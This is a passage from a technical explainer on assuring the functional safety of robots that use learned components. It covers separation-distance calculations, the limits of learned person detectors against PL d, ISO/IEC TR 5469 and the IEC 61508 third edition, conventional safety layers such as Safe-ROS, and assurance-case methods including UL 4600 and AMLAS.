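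A stop that works every time is still useless if it comes too late. The protective separation distance is the shortest distance that a robot may allow between its moving parts and a person. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the formula from ISO/TS 15066 is now in a binding annex of ISO 10218-2. Simplified to constant speeds, it is:

distance = walking speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + arm speed × reaction time + stopping distance of the arm + allowances

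The person keeps walking until the arm stops, so the walking speed applies to the whole period. The arm moves at full speed while the system reacts, then covers its stopping distance as it brakes. The allowances cover how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it, and errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose the warehouse robot's base stands still while the arm works. A worker approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the usual figure for walking, and the arm moves towards the worker at 1 metre per second. With a conventional sensor, the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds. It then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop, and the allowances are 0.3 metres. If the maker replaces the sensor with a learned detector that needs another 0.3 seconds to process its images, the reaction time rises to 0.4 seconds.

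| Part of the distance | Conventional sensor | Learned detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worker walking | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m |
| Arm moving during the reaction | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1 × 0.4 = 0.40 m |
| Arm braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total | 1.19 m | 1.97 m |

Every extra tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres. The maker's two-metre threshold for the robot is still enough, but with only 3 centimetres to spare. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two speeds in its own example and gets 1.90 metres.

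The extra distance makes the robot stop more often. If the arm works in the middle of an aisle 2.5 metres wide, a worker can walk past along the shelves at a distance of about 1.25 metres. The arm can keep working with the conventional sensor, but with the learned detector it has to stop for everyone who passes. People already complain that robots using this method stop too often. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) attributes unnecessary halts to the usual assumption that a person's speed is constant. Its controller also uses the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and robot will come while the robot brakes.

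The formula's result depends on the accuracy of the values put into it. ISO's 2010 standard on placing safeguards gives approach speeds that have been proven in practice, but they do not account for people who run, jump or fall. A worker running at 3 metres per second would need a distance of 1.75 metres even with the faster sensor. The stopping time can also be uncertain. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid whose stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride. The researchers had to rely on the longest stopping times they had measured, and they had no validated failure rate for the robot's side of the reaction.

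Testers can at least measure the result for a particular robot. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications*, a protocol for factory and warehouse robot arms with 3D laser sensors, uses a high-speed camera to check whether the robot keeps its distance from people.

### Why a learned detector does not fit the scale

The scale works well for parts that wear out or break. Lundteigen's example includes a contactor, the heavy switch that cuts power to a motor. After two million operations, 10% of a large batch will have failed dangerously. If the contactor operates once a minute for 16 hours a day, that works out at one dangerous failure in 57 years. The manufacturer can measure the failure rate by switching a batch on and off in a laboratory, because each operation is much like the one before.

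A learned detector can miss a person even when all the hardware works. For example, a camera may take a clear picture of a worker in a grey jacket kneeling among grey boxes, and the computer may run the model without an error, but the model finds no person. If it ran on the same picture again, it would miss the worker again. Nothing has broken, so the miss is not a random hardware failure and is not counted in any component's failure rate. A maker could correctly calculate that the camera and computer reach PL d and still learn almost nothing about whether the robot will stop for that worker.

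A miss is closer to a systematic failure. Neither standard has engineers calculate a rate for software design mistakes. Instead, engineers try to prevent these mistakes by writing a specification, dividing the program into modules, reviewing the code and testing each module against what it should do. A trained model has no modules of that kind and no complete specification to test against. DGUV notes that the software section of ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for software that uses AI. IEC 62061 leaves the design of complex programmable electronics to IEC 61508, where the same problem arises.

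Converting the detector's miss rate to misses per hour still shows how far it is from these limits. Suppose the detector misses one person in 10,000, which would be excellent for a vision model. With ten encounters an hour, it would miss someone once in 1,000 hours on average, or 1,000 times per million hours. The limit for PL d is one per million hours, and even PL a, the lowest level, allows fewer than 100. To stay within PL d, the detector could miss no more than one person in ten million.

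The comparison is rough, because a failed brake stays failed until somebody notices, while a detector's miss may last for only one encounter. But even if each hardware failure left 100 people unprotected before anyone found it, a function at the limit of PL d would leave 100 people unprotected per million hours, a tenth as many as the detector.

If a robot's camera misses a worker in a grey jacket in one picture, it is likely to miss them in the next, because they look much the same. The camera takes dozens of pictures a second, and if the misses were independent, a few pictures would be enough to make a complete miss almost impossible.

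A second detector has a similar weakness. If two detectors each missed one person in 10,000 and their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. That would be 0.1 misses per million hours, well within the limit for PL d. But if just 1% of the misses were common to both, perhaps because neither model had seen many kneeling people in training, both would miss the same person about ten times per million hours, which is ten times the limit. The maker would have to show that the detectors share fewer than one miss in a thousand. Designers can avoid much of this problem by leaving the protective stop to a conventional sensor.

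### How long a test would take

The maker could instead run the robot and count the misses. To calculate how many hours this takes, suppose misses occur independently at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of no miss in one short interval is slightly below 1. Multiplying these chances over all the intervals in *T* hours gives *e*^(−*λT*), the chance of a test with no misses.

The maker wants to show that *λ* is below one per million hours. If the true rate were exactly one per million, a test of a million hours would still have a 37% chance of finding no misses, so a clean result would prove little. For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a detector this bad would pass only 5% of the time:

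*e*^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln(20)/*λ* ≈ 3.0/*λ*

With *λ* at one per million hours, *T* is about three million hours without a miss. This would take one robot running day and night 342 years, or 1,000 robots 125 days. At ten encounters an hour, the test covers about 30 million encounters. If the detector misses one person, the test must run for about 4.7 million hours. Showing that a detector meets the limit for PL e would take ten times as long as for PL d.

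The calculation depends on several assumptions, and a warehouse could break any of them:

- The rate is constant. ISO makes the same assumption in the failure-rate formulas of a draft report on ISO 13849, and tells users to verify that it applies to their system. Yang and colleagues warn that the inputs to a robot's perception drift in operation and that its performance degrades. Dirt on the lens would be enough.
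- The misses are independent. If the same worker in the same grey jacket walks past 500 times, the test contains far less information than 500 different people would provide.
- The test matches the operating conditions. Three million hours in well-lit aisles with standing workers show little about a dim aisle where people kneel.
- Somebody notices every miss. If the arm happens to be out of reach, a miss leaves no trace unless a second system records who was there. That system has to be better than the detector at finding people.
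- The detector stays the same. A retrained model can make different mistakes, so the count starts again. A maker with 1,000 robots running day and night that retrained the model every month would never get past a quarter of the hours it needs.

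## Where a learned component may sit in the safety design

A maker who keeps the learned detector out of the protective stop does not have to prove that the detector almost never misses a person. The robot can still use many learned components elsewhere, and the safety argument then depends on where each one sits and what its mistakes can cause.

### Three arrangements

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report numbered TR 5469, covers three ways of combining AI with safety functions:

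- AI performs the safety function. In the warehouse, the learned model detects the worker and triggers the stop.
- AI controls the machine, and a conventional safety function protects people from it. The learned model steers the robot, and a laser scanner with rule-based electronics stops it.
- Engineers use AI to design or develop a safety function. A coding assistant might write part of the program for the scanner's controller, and the finished robot might contain no learned component at all.

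TR 5469 is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements, so a maker cannot claim compliance with it. In June 2024 the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as a national standard, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), so the Indian version sets no requirements either.

### Technology classes and usage levels

ISO/IEC sorts AI technology into three classes, according to whether engineers have methods for showing that it is safe. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing functional-safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. Technology falls into class III if engineers cannot identify additional methods that would be sufficient to show that it is safe.

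The class depends on both the type of model and how well people understand the problem. ISO/IEC explains that where a known scientific relationship links a model's inputs to its outputs, the model can be transparent and complete enough to meet functional-safety requirements. For example, if the warehouse robot has a small model that predicts its braking distance from its speed and load, engineers can check the model against the physics formula over the whole range of speeds and loads. No formula describes what a person looks like to a camera, so the vision model is in class II at best.

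ISO/IEC also grades the use of AI, in six levels from A1 to D. The warehouse examples below are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Warehouse example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A learned detector triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A model checks the scanner for signs of wear |
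| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model writes the stopping program |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A model writes the program for a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The picking model drives towards people, so the scanner has to stop the robot more often |
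| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A model chooses the order in which to pick boxes |

The class and the level together determine what a maker can do. With class I technology, the maker can apply existing standards at any level. Class II needs additional requirements, for which ISO/IEC offers a three-stage method. The maker sets acceptance criteria for collecting the data, training the model and running the trained model. For class III, ISO/IEC has identified no sufficient set of methods, except at level D, where conventional risk reduction provides the safety and the maker need not make a safety claim for the model.

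*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a level D design outside robotics. The AI system predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the result to the operators. An emergency shutdown system, built on a conventional safety controller, acts independently of the AI system. The designers point out that level D also allows them to update the model while it is in use.

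That freedom would matter to the warehouse robot's maker too. If the picking model were at level D, the maker could retrain it every month without reopening the safety argument for the stop. But a picking model that steers the robot is more likely to be at level C. Suppose the stopping function is a single chain that tests itself, and retraining raises the number of stops from ten an hour to 60. Such a chain must test itself 100 times as often as people trigger it, so it would now have to run a test every 0.6 seconds instead of every 3.6. The maker could prevent this by using ordinary software to keep the robot's speed and routes within fixed limits, so that no version of the model can cause more stops than the engineers designed the chain to handle.

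### The third edition of IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, predates this classification. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), its software part lists AI as "not recommended" at SIL 2 or above, because AI may make software harder to understand, predict and verify against its specification. The paper counts IEC 62061, the machinery standard, among those that are equally strict. The IEC 61508 entry is labelled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it is debatable whether it covers a camera model that detects people. Even if it does, makers can still use the model if they justify the choice and the assessor agrees.

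The drafts of the third edition use ISO/IEC's classes. Part 1 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), which contains the general requirements, applies the standard to class I software, and to class II software together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note, which allows engineers to apply safety integrity levels (SILs) to the hardware that runs such software. The warehouse robot's maker could therefore claim SIL 2 for the computer that runs a class III detector, but no SIL for the detector itself.

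This exclusion matters in practice because of how IEC 61508 handles design mistakes. IEC concedes in the draft that nobody can generally quantify the probability of a systematic failure, but it lets a maker claim the target failure rate for a safety function if the maker has met all the standard's requirements. Makers of class III software have no set of requirements to meet, so they cannot make that claim.

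The draft of Part 3, on software, differs from Part 1 in listing classes II and III together as software to which the standard applies, and it refers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 for details (IEC, 2025). The difference may be a drafting slip, since Part 3 is meant for use only together with Part 1. The foreword to the Part 3 draft states that all the requirements on AI are limited to references to external guidance. An annex on "data driven systems" does not seem to be an exception, because its headings concern systems that engineers set up with configurable parameters.

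IEC members finished voting on the final text of the new edition on 13 November 2026. The catalogue entries for Parts 1 and 3 recorded the close of voting but no result, and both parts were still in development. According to IEC (2026), the scope in the final text of Part 1 still uses the technology classes to explain how the standard relates to AI, and still refers makers to external guidance. The list of changes to Part 3 contains no requirement for AI. Engineers who need guidance on building a learned safety function will have to look in TS 22440.

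That specification has requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. A joint working group of ISO/IEC's AI committee and IEC's functional-safety committee is writing it, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. DIN says Part 1 covers the same three arrangements as TR 5469 and is meant to be used with the applicable functional-safety standards. Part 3 was still unpublished when a round of voting or comment on it closed on 10 April 2026. If IEC 61508 comes out before TS 22440 is complete, makers of class II components will have to meet requirements that are still in draft.

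### Learned components as design tools

Using AI only in development is the least troublesome of the three arrangements, because engineers can check the tool's output before it goes into a robot. If a coding assistant writes the stopping program for the scanner's controller, the result is ordinary code that engineers can review line by line and test against a written specification, which they cannot do with a trained detector.

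The third edition of IEC 61508 has a new annex on software tools that engineers use during development. It covers how to classify a tool by its use, what documentation the tool needs, and how far a record of past use justifies confidence in it, though its headings do not mention AI. An AI assistant whose supplier replaces the model every few months would have only a short record. In its 2025 draft definitions, IEC also distinguishes direct verification, which checks a tool's output without relying on another software tool, from indirect verification, which does rely on one.

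The distinction is useful if the maker wants an AI assistant to write both the program and its tests. Suppose the assistant misreads the specification and makes the robot stop when a person is within 1.19 *feet*. If it also writes the tests, it may repeat the mistake, and the program will pass. An engineer who measures the stopping distance with a tape would find the error.

### A conventional safety layer around a learned model

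In the second arrangement the learned model drives the warehouse robot, and a separate conventional layer limits what the robot can do. Suppose the layer consists of a certified laser scanner, sensors that measure the speed of the wheels and joints, and a safety controller that can cut power to the motors and apply the brakes. The controller never reads the model's commands. It stops the robot if the robot's speed exceeds a limit that depends on the distance to the nearest object.

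Engineers can calculate these limits in advance from the formula for protective separation distance. With the earlier values for a conventional sensor, and brakes that slow the arm at the same rate from any speed, the required distance at an arm speed of *v* metres per second is:

0.46 + 0.58*v* + 0.15*v*² metres

| Arm speed | Minimum distance to the worker | Energy of a moving 20-kilogram box |
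| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 m/s | 1.19 m | 10 joules |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.79 m | 2.5 joules |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.61 m | 0.6 joules |

The controller limits the arm to half speed when a worker comes within 1.19 metres and to quarter speed within 0.79 metres, and it stops the arm if the worker comes within 0.61 metres. It can also limit force by monitoring the torque in each joint and stopping the arm if it presses on something harder than expected.

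With this design, the robot slows down even if the vision model fails to notice a kneeling worker or commands a speed of 3 metres per second. The protection also works after a bad retraining run, or if an intruder takes over the model but cannot reach the safety controller. The stop doesn't depend on the model, so engineers only have to add up the failure rates of the scanner, controller and brakes to calculate its reliability.

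All of this requires the safety controller to be separate from the model. If the controller's program ran on the same computer as the model, a crash could disable both. If stop commands could reach the motors only through the model's software, the model could block them.

### What the conventional layer misses

A typical safety scanner measures distances in one horizontal plane, often at about shin height, so it detects the legs of a worker standing in the aisle but not an arm reaching through the shelf from the next aisle, or a worker leaning into the zone from a ladder just outside it. The maker can add more sensors, but each one protects only the space it covers.

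Speed limits also do little about falling boxes. A 20-kilogram box moving at 1 metre per second has 10 joules of kinetic energy, but the same box releases about 290 joules if it falls 1.5 metres from a shelf. If a suction gripper loses its vacuum when the power is cut, every protective stop drops the load. Braking too sharply is also dangerous, because stopping the arm from 1 metre per second in 0.05 seconds would require the gripper to hold the box with a force of more than twice its weight.

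Other accidents happen after the robot has left. A learned model might put a heavy box down with half its base over the edge of a shelf, or stack a carton of glass bottles under a carton of tools. The robot moves slowly, with nobody nearby, and stays within every limit in the safety controller, but the box falls on somebody an hour later. To prevent this, the maker needs another kind of safety function, such as a sensor that checks whether the shelf supports the whole box, or a rule that limits heavy boxes to the bottom shelf. The maker can write such rules for boxes, but a household robot that handles knives, pans and medicines would need far more of them.

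Falls are the hardest hazard for the layer to prevent. The box-picking robot could tip over if it brakes suddenly with a heavy box held high, so the layer would have to limit the combination of speed, reach and load. A humanoid can fall when its power is cut, so the layer would have to rely on a balance controller, which may itself be learned.

### Safe-ROS

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a research version of the conventional layer for robots that run on ROS, a widely used robotics software framework. Their architecture has one subsystem for normal operation, which may include neural networks, and a separate safety system that can override it. They tried it on a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini robot whose task was to inspect a nuclear waste store.

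The safety system's only rule is that the robot must stop immediately if its lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. A small program written in the Gwendolen language applies the rule. When it requests a stop, another program replaces every speed command from the navigation software with zero. Both programs are short enough to analyse exhaustively, unlike the navigation software.

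The researchers used two kinds of formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets a stated property. They first wrote the rule as a logical formula:

G(too_close → F stopped)

G means "always" and F means "eventually", so whenever the robot is too close to an obstacle, it must eventually stop. A model checker then explored every possible execution of the Gwendolen program and confirmed the property. The program that replaces the commands was modelled in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The model was proved to send only zero speeds while a stop request is active, and otherwise to pass commands on unchanged.

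The researchers then tested the whole system in simulation, where the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The safety system stopped the robot so often that they adjusted the navigation software to avoid tight spaces, but the safety system still intervened several more times. In a later laboratory test, they moved cones and barrels from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. They did not report the number of trials or any measured stopping distances.

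In the proofs, "eventually" sets no deadline, because the model checker could not handle explicit times, so a robot that stopped an hour later would satisfy the formula. The proofs also cover only the program's internal record that the robot has stopped, not the actual motion of its wheels. The 5-centimetre threshold leaves little room for delay. With the warehouse arm's reaction time and braking, a robot could stop within that distance of a fixed obstacle only if moving at less than 0.33 metres per second, and a person walking towards it would cover 16 centimetres before it reacted.

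Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that the two subsystems shared a computer and a lidar, which a real deployment should avoid, and that stopping near a hazard may not be safe. Their navigation software used conventional probabilistic methods, so the experiment did not test the safety layer with a learned controller. It does show that engineers can prove properties of a small safety program even when they can prove almost nothing about the software it supervises.

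### A learned component inside the safety function

The scanner in the conventional layer cannot distinguish a worker from a pallet. The robot therefore slows or stops for a pallet left in the aisle as it would for a person, and the warehouse loses time. The maker will be tempted to let a camera and a model, which can usually distinguish the two, cancel unnecessary stops.

Where a learned model may sit in the safety design depends on what happens when it is wrong. If the model can only make the robot more cautious, for instance by slowing it when the camera shows a worker about to step out from behind a rack, a mistake leaves the scanner's protection intact. The maker cannot count on the model in the reliability calculation, but does not need to. If the model can cancel the scanner's stop, mistaking a crouching worker for a pallet removes that protection. The model is then part of the safety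 function, at usage level A1, and the function must reach PL d with the model's mistakes included. In the EU, the maker may also have to use a notified body.

ISO/IEC covers design measures for this case, including redundancy and diversity, mechanisms that detect when to switch away from the AI, and statistical evaluation. Each can be tried on the detector from the previous section, which misses one person in 10,000, while PL d allows about one in ten million.

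With redundancy, a second sensor has to catch at least 999 of every 1,000 people the first one misses. A thermal camera is a better choice than a second ordinary camera because it can detect a worker in a grey jacket among grey boxes as easily as one in a red jacket. But the two cameras still share some weaknesses, such as difficulty detecting a worker who is mostly hidden behind a rack.

The maker must also show that the thermal camera detects the people the first camera misses. To establish this with 95% confidence for at least 999 out of 1,000 of them, the maker would need about 3,000 such misses, with the thermal camera detecting the person every time. Since the first camera misses only one person in 10,000, collecting 3,000 misses in normal operation would take 30 million encounters, as many as testing the whole system at once. Redundancy therefore makes the robot safer but does not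 shorten the testing needed to demonstrate its safety. The maker can save time only by staging difficult cases, and then it has to argue that they resemble real ones.

A monitor for unfamiliar input compares each picture with the training data and, if the picture is too different, makes the robot behave as though a person were there. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm in 99% of the encounters in which the detector would miss somebody. The detector and monitor together would then miss one person in a million. At ten encounters an hour, that is ten misses per million hours, still ten times the limit for PL d.

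False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. If it wrongly flags one picture in 1,000 and checks ten pictures a second, it stops the robot unnecessarily 36 times an hour. Requiring three flagged pictures in a row would remove most false alarms, but it would add 0.2 seconds to the reaction time and therefore 52 centimetres to the separation distance. The learned detector is slower than the scanner and already needs 1.97 metres, so the total would be about 2.5 metres, the full width of the aisle. The monitor can also miss detector errors, because the detector can be wrong about a picture that resembles its training data. For example, a worker in grey kneeling among grey boxes looks much like a shelf of boxes, which is very common in the training data.

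A maker that relies on statistical evidence has to test the detector under each operating condition, because total test hours are not enough. To show a miss rate below one in 10,000 for a single combination of posture, lighting and clothing, it needs about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. Five postures, four lighting levels and three kinds of clothing make 60 combinations, which require 1.8 million encounters. ISO/IEC also lists as a verification problem that engineers cannot separate one behaviour of a learned system from the rest. If the maker retrains the detector to recognise kneeling workers, its response to standing workers can change, so all 60 combinations need testing again.

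Training data can also make a model less safe. ISO/IEC warns that repeated training on observed cases gives more weight to common ones and steers a model away from rare but real ones. A warehouse that retrains its detector on images from ordinary days will collect thousands of pictures of people walking and few of people lying injured on the floor.

On these numbers, none of these measures reaches PL d by itself. Together they might, if the maker could show that they fail for different reasons. Methods such as AMLAS, which sets out an assurance argument for a learned component, help organise that kind of evidence. A maker who needs only a modest improvement would find it easier to keep the scanner's stop and use the learned model to make the robot more cautious.

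### Reading a certificate

It can be hard to tell from a product announcement whether a certified safety function contains a learned component. In February 2026, Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) announced that the MR-1 was the first high-speed industrial arm certified to work without a fence. The announcement credits "Physical AI". The arm can move at up to 10 metres per second with a 5-kilogram payload, and SGS Fimko, a Finnish testing company, certified all 47 of its safety functions at PL d.

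The announcement does not say that an assessor certified an AI system to detect people, though it is easy to read it that way. It describes the arm's detection as "range-based", meaning that it measures how far away things are, which conventional electronics can do. It does not state that any of the 47 functions contains a learned component. The AI could be entirely in the part of the robot that plans its work, in which case the product would be another example of the conventional layer.

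The certificate is not evidence that a learned detector can reach PL d. It is still an achievement, because a fast arm that reliably detects approaching objects and slows down is useful whatever method it uses. The MR-1 is certified only to Part 1 of ISO 10218, not Part 2, so a warehouse that bolted the arm to a moving base and added its own gripper would still have to assess the combination.

A buyer who wants to know whether a learned safety function has been certified should ask the maker for a list of the certified functions and the sensors and software each one depends on. If the list includes a learned model, the buyer should also ask which version the assessor examined, because the maker may have retrained the model since then.

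## What a maker's assurance case contains

An assurance case gives the maker's reasons for thinking that the whole robot is safe enough, whereas a list of certified functions shows a buyer which parts an assessor examined.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of a case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the arm stops before it reaches a worker". Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts people can trust, such as a record of brake tests. An argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. If engineers tested the brakes with an empty gripper, the argument has to explain why the arm would still stop in time when carrying a 20-kilogram box.

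The maker keeps splitting claims until evidence can support each one directly, and engineers often draw the result as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), one of the most widely used notations, has separate symbols for claims, the reasoning that splits them, evidence, context, assumptions and justifications. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a standard GSN example about a control system, whose assumptions include "All hazards have been identified". If that assumption is wrong, the system can be dangerous even if the rest of the diagram is correct.

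### A fragment for the warehouse robot

The top claim for the box-picking robot is again that it poses an acceptable risk to workers under its operating conditions (dry indoor aisles, boxes of up to 20 kilograms, adults with an hour's training). Suppose the robot has the conventional safety layer described earlier, and a learned model steers the arm and decides where to grip each box. The argument is that the risk is acceptable if the maker has found the hazards, the safety layer controls the robot's movement near people, and the robot rarely drops a box near anyone.

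| Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The maker has found the hazards and reduced the risk of each | Hazard log, risk assessment, notes from watching warehouse staff at work |
| 2. The safety layer slows or stops the robot in time, whatever the model commands | Claims 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 2.1 The scanner, controller and brakes together reach PL d | Failure rates that add up to 0.6 per million hours |
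| 2.2 The robot stops within the calculated distance | Stopping times measured with a 20-kilogram box at full reach |
| 2.3 The model cannot block a stop | Wiring diagrams, and tests in which engineers send dangerous commands |
| 3. The robot rarely drops a box near a worker | Claims 3.1 and 3.2 |
| 3.1 It drops fewer than one box in 100,000 | 300,000 test picks without a drop |
| 3.2 A worker is close enough to be hit during at most 1% of picks | A week's recordings of where workers walk |

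The maker needs claim 3 because the safety layer does little about falling loads. The figure of 300,000 picks is calculated the same way as the size of the person detector's test. Ten robots, each making 100 picks an hour day and night, could finish the picks in 13 days.

At 100 picks an hour, one drop in 100,000 picks is one drop every 1,000 hours. If a worker is close during 1% of picks, a robot drops a box near somebody once in 100,000 hours, or once in 20 years at 5,000 hours a year. A fleet of 1,000 robots would have 50 such drops a year. Not every such drop hits a person, but the maker still has to explain why 50 a year is acceptable.

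### The evidence bundle

The evidence bundle for a robot normally holds:

- a description of the robot, its operating conditions and its foreseeable misuse
- the hazard log and the risk assessment
- the safety requirements, with a PL or SIL for each safety function
- failure analyses and reliability calculations
- test reports from simulation, the laboratory and trial sites, including the failed tests
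- for each learned component, its data, training log and test results
- any mathematical proofs about the control software
- records of software versions, development tools and changes
- manuals and training material
- plans for monitoring the robot in use, and later the incident reports and field data

The learned component can account for a large part of the bundle. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a car's pedestrian-detecting emergency brake, reports that AMLAS, a method for learned components described below, produces 34 separate items.

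Lee and colleagues point out that developers often judge an AI system by comparing it with people or older systems that nobody formally certified. A maker that shows its robot drops fewer boxes than human pickers has shown an improvement, but hasn't shown that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### UL 4600

The third edition of UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is the latest in ANSI's catalogue. It came out in March 2023 and added examples for self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

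UL prescribes the topics that an autonomous vehicle's safety case must cover, including risk analysis, testing, development tools, data integrity, the vehicle's interactions with people who aren't driving it, and its whole life cycle. It provides long lists of prompts to help engineers check for omissions, and expects them to add their own items. UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case.

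The maker chooses the design method. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL 4600, first edition, 2020) requires a hazard log but accepts any reasonable way of compiling the list of hazards. It also sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass mark, so the warehouse robot's maker would itself have to justify 50 dropped boxes a year as acceptable.

Other standards can supply such figures. Makers may use standards such as ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 alongside UL 4600, but it does not require any of them. In Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a principal contributor to UL 4600 describes it as an umbrella under which the others fit, and expects most teams to use ISO 26262 or an American military standard. For automated driving, *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026)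 combines UL 4600 with ISO 5083, which contains the risk criteria and validation metrics that UL 4600 leaves out.

UL wrote the original prompts for light road vehicles, though it expects many of them to suit other ground vehicles. A warehouse robot's maker could follow the same approach and take the details from ISO 10218 and ISO 3691-4. The maker would gain most from UL's broad definition of what the case covers, which includes infrastructure and support services as well as the vehicle. In a warehouse, these would include the charging station, the wireless network and the people who clean the scanner's lens.

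### AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the method into six stages, each of which produces evidence and a piece of the argument. For the model that grips boxes, the stages would go roughly as follows.

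1. Scoping. Engineers decide which of the robot's safety requirements fall on the model. Conventional parts can lighten its burden. Since the scanner deals with approaching people, the model only has to avoid dropping boxes.
2. Requirements. Engineers translate "don't drop boxes" into something they can measure in the model's output, such as "find each edge of a box to within 2 centimetres". They also require it to do so in all the lighting that the warehouse uses.
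3. Data. They specify what the data must contain, then collect one set for training, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification.
4. Learning. Developers train several candidate models, test them, choose one and log their reasons.
5. Verification. Engineers check the chosen model against its requirements, using data that the developers have never seen.
6. Deployment. They install the model on the robot, test the whole robot in realistic scenarios, and log the model's errors.

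If a stage goes badly, the team returns to an earlier one.

Hawkins and colleagues ask whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Relevant data match the place where the system will work, so images from a camera at head height are of little use if the robot's camera is at knee height. Completeness is harder to achieve. In their example, a model that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction has 16,856 combinations to cover. They concede that most practical systems cannot cover everything, and ask developers to explain why the gaps do not matter. As an example of unbalanced data, they cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men provided 93.6% of its training data, although doctors would use it for women too.

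The people who collect the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and they keep the data hidden from the developers. If developers learned that the set contained 200 black boxes in shiny plastic wrap, they could train on similar pictures and pass the test with a model that still failed on other shiny surfaces.

AMLAS takes the robot's overall safety requirements as given, so it will not find a hazard that engineers overlooked. York's later guidance, SACE, covers the whole system in eight stages and sits above AMLAS, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) objects that AMLAS concentrates on development, does not fully deal with systems that keep learning in use, and has few tools to automate the work. York does offer a prototype tool that builds the case in Microsoft Visio, along with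 published examples such as a satellite system that detects wildfires (Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*).

Newer models may fit the method less well. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) finds existing approaches hard to apply to vision models that take instructions. If a warehouse robot obeyed spoken orders, its data would have to cover whatever a worker might say as well as the scenes its camera might capture.

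### AMLAS for reinforcement learning

AMLAS mainly concerns models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. Many robots learn to move by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, usually in simulation, and is rewarded when they work well. This leaves no fixed data set to inspect. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning under the name AMLAS-RL. Its data stage replaces the three data sets with three plans: one for training, one for the developers' tests, and one for verification by a separate team. The developers do not see the verification plan.

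In one example, a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, without hitting an obstacle or spending long in zones that could damage its cargo. In training, it was rewarded for getting closer to the goal, with a small penalty for each step in an unsafe zone and a large one for a collision. The developers tested the trained vehicle in 1,000 random layouts, and it passed. The verification team then tested it in 500 more random layouts and in 250 where it started right beside the obstacle.

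| Measure | Requirement | Developers' test | Verifiers' random test | Starting beside the obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The verification team also made 5,000 runs, used them to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle, and checked it with a model checker, which found no problem either. Only the test beside the obstacle revealed a problem, and Imrie and colleagues concluded that the team should go back to the data stage and revise the plans.

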